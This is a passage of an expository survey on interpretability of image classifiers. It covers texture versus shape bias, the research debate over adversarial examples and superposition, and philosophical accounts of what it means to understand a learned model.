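Hermann and colleagues asked whether convolution itself favours texture. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, made little difference.

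Ordinary training choices mattered more. Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8 per cent of a photograph, which often cuts off the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. In another series of networks, a combination of colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised the shape share to 62.2 per cent without any stylised images, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

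Linear probes trained on the activations of AlexNet's convolutional layers identified an image's shape 77.9 per cent of the time and its texture 65.6 per cent, although the network's own answers mostly followed texture. So the preference for texture arises partly from how the later layers use information about shape, not from a lack of that information.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, with three objections to the images and the procedure. The "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline. It also fills the background, so the images contain more texture than shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

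Their own test suppresses one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs, without introducing conflicting cues, and measures how much of the original accuracy remains. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names.

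| Accuracy retained | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks mainly rely on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on medical images, however, lost the most performance when colour was removed, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

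Both results can be true of one network, because the conflict test measures which cue has more weight when they disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the network can classify images without one of them. Suppose the score for each class is its shape evidence plus twice its texture evidence. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" scores 1 and "elephant" scores 2, so this network follows texture in every conflict. For an ordinary cat, "cat" scores 3. It still scores 1 without the texture and 2 without the shape, and all other classes score 0, so the network keeps its full accuracy when we remove either cue. In natural photographs the cues nearly always agree, so one can replace the other, much as floor area can replace the number of rooms in a house-price model.

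The suppression results are weaker evidence about texture than they appear in the table, because the filters differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, but the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. The retained accuracies of 80 and 28 per cent therefore don't reflect equal losses of texture and shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing people and networks on the same altered photographs is safer. People lost 2 per cent of their accuracy on the smoothed photographs and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent, so the network either depends more on texture or handles unfamiliar images less well.

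Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies side by side, such as a wall of bottles, as the "texture". Burgert and colleagues would probably call much of that local shape.

Other researchers have found further problems with the conflict images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture raises networks' shape scores, although the object's shape stays the same. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had 88 people identify the cues, and these people agreed far less about the textures than about the shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues also point out that a network with 8 per cent shape accuracy and 2 per cent texture accuracy gets the same shape share as one with 80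 per cent shape accuracy and 20 per cent texture accuracy.

Their replacement test uses pictures that show only shape, for classes such as hourglasses, or only texture, for classes such as brain coral. It scores how highly the network ranks the right class among all its classes. ResNet-50's texture share is 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older images. But the new pictures don't set shape against texture, and the shape and texture pictures come from different classes, so the 0.49 depends partly on which classes the researchers chose. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that networks with basic ImageNet training usually classify by texture when style transfer sets it against shape, but not the stronger claim that they recognise ordinary objects by texture alone.

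### Adding up changes too small to see

Networks also respond to changes that, unlike texture, people can barely see. Such changes to a drawing moved the activations of InceptionV1's curve units by several standard deviations, and similarly small changes to a photograph can alter a network's final answer. An image deliberately altered slightly to cause a wrong answer is called an adversarial example.

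The linear case shows how this is possible. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose nobody may change a pixel by more than e. Changing pixel i moves the output by at most e|wᵢ|. To get the largest increase, we raise every pixel with a positive weight by e and lower every pixel with a negative weight by e. The total change is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100, so e = 0.02 moves the output by 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. In a logistic regression, moving the output by 2 can lower a probability from 73 to 27 per cent. Random changes are much less effective because they mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and we choose the sign of each pixel's change at random, the output typically moves by 0.02.

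Weights that cancel noise make a model more vulnerable to attack. The absolute weights in the model x₁ − x₂ add up to 2, while the best model that uses x₁ alone has a single weight of 0.2. An attacker can move the two inputs in opposite directions, which the noise never does.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though people could still read the digits. For a neural network, they used the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weight. Shifting each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, changed InceptionV1's classification of a photograph.

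Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. If it were right, the network's output would change in a nearly straight line along the direction of the attack, but it bends more in that direction than in random ones. The fact that small changes add up explains how thousands of them can have a large effect, but not why the network responds to those particular changes or whether they correspond to anything in the world.

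### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers often rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people do not recognize. They define a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature can be useful without being robust.

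For a weighted sum of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that connects this definition to the linear case. When no pixel may change by more than e, it becomes

usefulness under attack = (average of y × f(x)) − e × (sum of absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

Suppose the 10,000-pixel model's output has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. With e = 0.02, its usefulness under attack is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The model predicts well on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its predictions.

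To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled:

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph very slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered photograph with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

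A person looking at the new training set sees, for example, a dog labelled "frog". If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful about real frogs.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

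CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The most surprising result is in the last row, where every dog in the training set is labelled "frog". A network could fit that training set by learning that things that look like dogs are called frogs, but it would then get real dogs wrong. A network that gets them right must have learned the faint frog pattern in the altered dogs and the faint dog pattern in other altered photographs, and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs and dogs.

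Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are real, predictive properties of the photographs. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or an ear over a faint pattern that predicts equally well. Their conclusion would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns.

### Objections and replies

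In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of responses to the experiment that the journal *Distill* published in August 2019, Goh (2019) showed that visible features can leak into the version with random classes. Altering a photograph towards "frog" also makes it very slightly more froglike visibly, and because the labels are random, no other visible cue competes with this faint one. A linear model that used only robust features and was trained on these images reached 23.5 per cent accuracy. In the version with fixed classes, the same method reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the leak can't explain the experiment's result in that version.

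Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. He trained a network briefly, then took the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs reached 49.7 per cent accuracy. He argues that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second network partly reconstructs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that this agrees with their view. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because of the green background, the second learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

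In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found meaningless alterations by searching for ones that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs. Under one limit on the size of the alteration, these fooled a newly trained network 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard alterations. When he repeated the experiment with fixed wrong classes, networks trained on his images reached less than 3 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, while those trained on images with standard alterations reached 24 to 33 per cent.

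Nakkiran also built a dataset with no hidden pattern. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could still classify the images correctly when each pixel changed by up to 0.9, but changes of 0.01 were enough to fool a network that had memorised the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept both of his findings and say they never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Nakkiran's other experiment also strengthens their case against Wallace. Its images were also labelled with a trained network's wrong answers, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs.

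Later work supports a mixed picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared how an altered image affects the network under attack with how it affects four others that differ only in their random starting weights. When the alterations were very small, a sizeable share of successful attacks had almost no effect on the other networks, but most attacks with larger alterations affected them too. The attacks that affected only one network were also easier to undo. After a random crop, slight rotation or similar change, the network labelled about 86 per cent of these images correctly again, while it still mislabelled 95 per cent of those made with a standard attack.

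Crawford and colleagues also weaken a companion result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training photographs to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on these photographs produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, the network kept only 2.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.6 per cent for one trained directly on altered images. They found that the rebuilt photographs still contained fragile features.

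### Is superposition the cause?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. If a layer gives its features overlapping directions, a small change to one feature slightly changes the readouts of others. These slight changes can add up across features, as they do across pixels in the linear case. Suppose a "frog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Increasing each of these by 0.05 raises the frog readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although no frog is present.

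In small artificial networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rises with the number of features stored per unit. Gorton and Lewis later confirmed this with a different attack. They also found that making the networks more resistant, by training them on attacked inputs, reduced the number of features they stored. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to overlapping features.

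Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet18. With the same number of active components, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. Activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation. In the last part of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active components from 126 to 351, as their account predicts.

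On this account, the second network in the mislabelling experiment learns from combinations of ordinary useful features that interfere with one another, so a special class of invisible features isn't necessary to explain the result. But superposition can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. The logistic regression for 3s and 7s has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and a small change to each pixel still made it fail almost every time. Gorton and Lewis allow for other causes, since they cannot change superposition in a real network and see whether its resistance to adversarial examples changes.

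### Understanding a pattern that nobody can see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that make explanations look natural, such as smoothness penalties on synthesised images, may hide part of what the network uses.

Anyone can make a faint alteration visible by multiplying it by 50, but the result usually looks like noise. Even for 3s and 7s, where the best alteration is the sign of each weight, Goodfellow and colleagues could not recognise anything in it related to the two digits. People may still have some ability to recognise such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance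 on most of the images.

Researchers can also study a pattern they don't recognise. They can measure how strongly it affects the output, how well it predicts the class in new photographs, and whether other networks respond to it. They can also describe some of these patterns. In their replies, for example, Engstrom and colleagues discuss networks that classify photographs using only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. Such measurements describe the function and the data, but they don't explain why frogs and that pattern go together. The pattern might come from the animal's skin, the usual background, or the way cameras and image files record fine detail. If it comes from the camera, it could disappear with the next camera model and, as with the asthma rule, high accuracy on data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

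Another response is to change the network by training it on attacked images, which reduces its reliance on fragile patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the resulting weights were easier to interpret. But this produces a different network, so explaining the new network does not explain the original.

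## Rival accounts of understanding a learned model

Researchers can measure how strongly a network responds to a pattern that people cannot see and still disagree about whether they understand the network. Sometimes they disagree because some are asking about the function the network computes and others about the data or the world. But people who ask the same question also set different standards for an answer, and a model can meet one and fail another.

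### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that many papers called a model interpretable without explaining what they meant. He concluded that the word covers several properties, and that a model can have one of them and lack another. The claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore neither true nor false until somebody fixes a definition. Lipton separates three ways in which people can understand how a model works:

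- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the learned numbers and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, learned number and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people know how the training algorithm behaves, for example whether it always arrives at a single solution.

Applied to three models, his definitions give these results:

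| | Los Angeles regression | Regression on thousands of engineered inputs | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No | No |
| Decomposability | Mostly | No | Pixels yes, most units no |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | No |

InceptionV1 fails the first test. A person doing one multiplication per second would need 79 days to use each of its 6.8 million weights once, and the convolutional layers reuse theirs at every position. But a large model can still take few steps to run. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, but each prediction requires answering only 20 questions. Lipton suggests that model size and the work needed for one prediction may call for separate notions of simulatability.

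The regression only "mostly" passes the second test because its coefficients depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The middle column contains his main argument against linear models. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can interpret. To reach similar accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs. It's hard to say what a coefficient means if its input is the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages. So the choice is often between algorithmic transparency and decomposability.

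Rudin objects, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. The pneumonia data support this, since a model made of readable curves did slightly better on them than random forests. But those data came as a table of meaningful measurements, and Lipton's argument is strongest for raw signals. Even for raw signals, his argument shows only a small advantage for networks, because the brightness of one pixel is easy to understand as a measurement but reveals almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a cat.

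Lipton's complaint about undefined terms still applies, because later researchers have kept his terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats them as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong by Lipton's definitions. The model 3V₁ − 2V₂ is simulatable because anyone can calculate it. But if the owner of the data won't reveal what V₁ and V₂ measure, nobody can interpret the coefficients, so the model isn't decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the calculation from input to output instead of to training. By that definition InceptionV1 is algorithmically transparent, because anyone with a copy can inspect every multiplication.

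His three properties also don't establish whether understanding a model helps anyone. The apartment buyers' model was simulatable, but seeing its coefficients did not help people catch its mistakes. Lipton does ask for evidence that methods such as heatmaps, which explain a prediction without showing how the model works, are useful. He says their advocates should state an objective and show that the method achieves it. He also warns that explanations designed to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, as when colleges disguise discrimination by attributing admissions decisions to "leadership".

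### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that a trained network may have no explanation that a person could grasp. Their argument has three premises:

1. So far, people have understood a system only when they had a compact description of it.
2. A network that does a complicated task well contains a great deal of information about the world, and most of this information cannot be compressed.
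3. The program that defines and trains such a network can take fewer than 100 lines.

They conclude that people understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and may never understand the weights that result.

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to illustrate what they mean by compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. However many rules a Go player learns, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. They think recognising objects resembles Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

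They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet. It was hard to get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would fill 200 pages at 500 to a page, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

The Los Angeles regression has a short recipe, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and a short result, seven numbers, whereas an image network has only a short recipe. Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if there were a language in which someone could write a program that builds a powerful network without training. The hand-set curve circuit passes this test for drawn curves, and GPT-6 Astra's Breakout networks pass it for a simple video game. But Astra's networks for handwritten digits classified only half the images correctly, as one would expect if digits are more like Go than like tic-tac-toe.

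There is some evidence that training itself compresses a network's description. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network relies on memorised training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Measures of the network's complexity usually fall at that point, as if it had replaced a list of examples with a rule. This shows that the description can get shorter, but not that it gets short enough for a person to understand. The best-known cases of grokking also involve arithmetic, where there is a short rule to find.

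A more serious problem is that the recipe is too general to answer many of the questions people have. The same training code can produce a network that treats asthma as protective and, from different hospital records, one that doesn't. Lillicrap and Kording would answer that the data are part of the recipe, and that knowing how a network came about is more useful for changing it than having its weights. That helps an engineer who plans to train another network, but not a doctor who has to decide whether to use this one, and by Lillicrap and Kording's own account nobody can take in the training data as a whole.

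Their first premise is also open to doubt. Someone can understand how a dictionary works without knowing the definitions in it, and an account of how a network combines its stored facts might be short even if the list of facts is long. Lillicrap and Kording discuss a similar idea from physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each atom. They reply that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells are not, and that no such compact model could do a complicated task. But an explanation doesn't have to do the task. They accept that rough summaries can be useful for prediction, and they leave open whether people will one day understand an ImageNet network or whether only a more intelligent AI could.

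Lipton disagrees with Lillicrap and Kording about training. Lillicrap and Kording say people "undeniably understand" the code, while Lipton says nobody understands how deep learning's training methods work or can guarantee that they will work on a new problem. They mean different things by understanding. Students can learn to write and modify the code, but they cannot predict from it what the network will learn.

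Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, partly agree with each account. They agree that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. But they call current understanding primitive, because engineers found most training methods by trial and error and theory has little influence on daily practice. They argue that a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is now emerging. It would predict broad statistics of training and of the finished network, as physics does for a gas. One of their examples of a simple empirical law is the neural feature ansatz, the formula that relates a layer's kernels to the gradients of the output. If the theory succeeds, the training recipe will explain more about the finished network than it does today, though probably not why a particular network mistakes a particular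 cat for a car.

### A network as a mechanism

Biologists explain hearts and cells without compressing them into a few lines. Rabiza argues that researchers can explain networks in the same way:

1. To explain why something happens, we have to find the mechanism that produces it, meaning its parts, what they do and how they are organised.
2. Training gives different parts of a network different functions.
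3. Researchers can identify these parts and functions with methods that have worked in biology.

The methods are decomposition, localisation and recomposition. Decomposition divides a task into smaller tasks, or a system into smaller parts. Localisation shows which part performs which task. Recomposition, an optional step, builds a working model from the findings. The research on curve detectors used all three methods. An explanation can stop at any level a field treats as unproblematic, so an account of curve detectors does not have to explain how a computer chip multiplies.

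Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most work on explaining AI divides the problem into pieces and fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety. They think mechanistic interpretability fills this gap. Explaining a whole system is an ambitious standard, and the curve research covers only a small part of InceptionV1.

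Some philosophers of science would not call a network a mechanism. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must describe every causally relevant part, and a network is mathematics that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that an explanation that leaves out physical details, which philosophers call a mechanism sketch, can still be correct about how the parts work together. A sketch seems enough for most purposes, since the same weights give practically the same classifications on different machines. Rabiza accepts that a sketch would miss faults caused by the hardware.

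The harder objection is that large networks may not divide into separate parts. If what each unit does depends on thousands of others, describing it separately explains little. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has argued that a map of a network's parts would be insufficient because the parts are so small, simple and numerous. Rabiza answers that researchers can choose larger parts, such as circuits, or the components that sparse autoencoders find. But many of those components change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different starting weights, which makes them a weak basis for a mechanism. Rabiza concedes that the method may work only for small subsystems in practice. Where it fails, he suggests studying the overall pattern of connections, as network scientists do with other complex systems.

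A regression easily meets the mechanist standard because its parts are a few products and a sum, but knowing these parts is not enough to explain their function. In the model x₁ − x₂, x₂ clearly lowers the output, but saying that its function is to cancel noise requires knowing how the two inputs vary together in the data. For an image network, success means predicting what happens when somebody removes or rebuilds a part. Lillicrap and Kording's test is a demanding version of this, so the two camps can agree that the curve circuit is a success for drawn curves. They disagree about whether the rest of the network will turn out to be like it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as having many intriguing results but still no agreed framework and little consensus about its basic concepts.

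### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Someone who fully understands a model may still learn nothing from it about the world. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can also learn about the world from a model they don't understand well. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

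She begins with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, it stays when five are different and moves when six are. Although no counter moves merely because it is in the minority, the board ends up segregated. The lesson is the same whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. At first, the model showed only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. It could help explain real cities only with evidence that people move for such reasons, and limited evidence came about twenty years later.

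Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Task | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Identify skin cancer in photographs | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Deep Patient | Predict 78 medical problems from health records | Partial |
| Face classifier | Guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak |

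Deep Patient was more accurate than competing models, but it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than disease. The face classifier could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time when given five photographs of each. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and profile-picture conventions, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

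Since the networks are equally opaque but people can learn different amounts from them, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference. The comparison supports the claim that evidence matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases.

Critics also argue that the two problems are hard to separate. To know that a melanoma classifier is linked to melanoma, we have to know that it responds to the mole. Strong medical evidence about moles would not have revealed that some networks relied on timestamps instead. Sullivan does require some knowledge of the model, because she thinks nobody could learn much from a complete black box. She also thinks heatmaps can show whether a network relies on a misleading cue, but this overstates their reliability, since some barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

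In a later paper, Sullivan specifies that people need to know which high-level features a model relies on, but not the details of its inner workings. This requirement is easier to defend, because researchers can sometimes identify those features by changing the input, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed captions from photographs. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* also concedes that researchers need both better evidence for the link and more transparency about the model when a mistake would do more harm.

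In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Schelling's model began with a possible cause and lacked data. A trained network is already grounded in data, but its users don't know what causes the associations it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and compares learned models to phenomenological models, which scientists use to describe a regularity without explaining it. The asthma rule fits this description well, because the records established the association but not its cause. The face classifier fits less well, because people who post photographs on a dating site may not be representative of anyone else, which puts the link itself in doubt.

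Sullivan's account can reverse the usual ranking of models. The Los Angeles regression has only seven numbers, which anyone can read, but it gives little understanding of homelessness because so little evidence connects its coefficients to causes. Doctors may still learn something about skin cancer from the melanoma classifier, despite its millions of weights. The regression would do better on Lipton's simulatability test. Sullivan's question may not apply to InceptionV1, since few people use an image network to learn what makes an animal a dog, and she accepts that some classifiers only make predictions and that there may be nothing to explain with them.

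### Interpretability as a means to something else

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether people should be looking for interpretability in the first place. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property captures what they mean.
2. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination.
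3. They can often achieve those goals without interpreting the algorithm.

She concludes that researchers should, where possible, describe the problem in terms of these goals rather than as a lack of interpretability, because interpretability is only one possible solution.

Her first premise resembles Lipton's complaint, but she asks researchers to say what they want interpretability for, whereas he asks them to choose a definition. She also argues against relying on mechanisms. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her paper in *Against Interpretability*, explains that a description of how an input activates a path through a network is not a justification. When we ask someone why they gave an answer, we don't want an account of their neurons firing. Similarly, a complete description of the circuit behind a loan refusal might not show whether the refusal was fair.

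Inspecting a model's internals can even be misleading. In the job applicant example, an auditor who read the weights might have deleted the variable that kept the predictions independent of group. Comparing equally able applicants from both groups would have shown the auditor that the model treats them alike.

In the pneumonia case, however, the team found the asthma rule by reading a model, and nobody had known in advance to test for it. Goals such as safety may therefore depend on inspection whenever people cannot list the possible failures beforehand. Krishnan can accept this, because she claims only that interpretation is often unnecessary, and she says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar but more specific position on medicine. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working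 on new patients or leads the doctors who use it to make worse decisions.

Krishnan values interpretation when it helps to achieve a further goal, so visible coefficients alone do not make a regression a success. In the apartment experiments, the goal was an accurate price, and a short warning about an odd layout helped more with this than the coefficients did. An image network that screens for skin cancer succeeds if it is accurate for the people who will use it, and interpreting it is worthwhile if that helps to make it accurate. Sullivan notes that the melanoma classifier's training photographs showed mainly white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients. Discovering this requires testing the classifier on photographs of those patients, which can be done without a diagram of its circuits.

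Her argument has less force for people who study networks out of curiosity. Someone who asks how InceptionV1 detects a curve wants an account of the circuit for its own sake, and has no further goal that a different method could serve. Simon and colleagues list this scientific curiosity, alongside safety and engineering, as a reason to seek a theory of deep learning.
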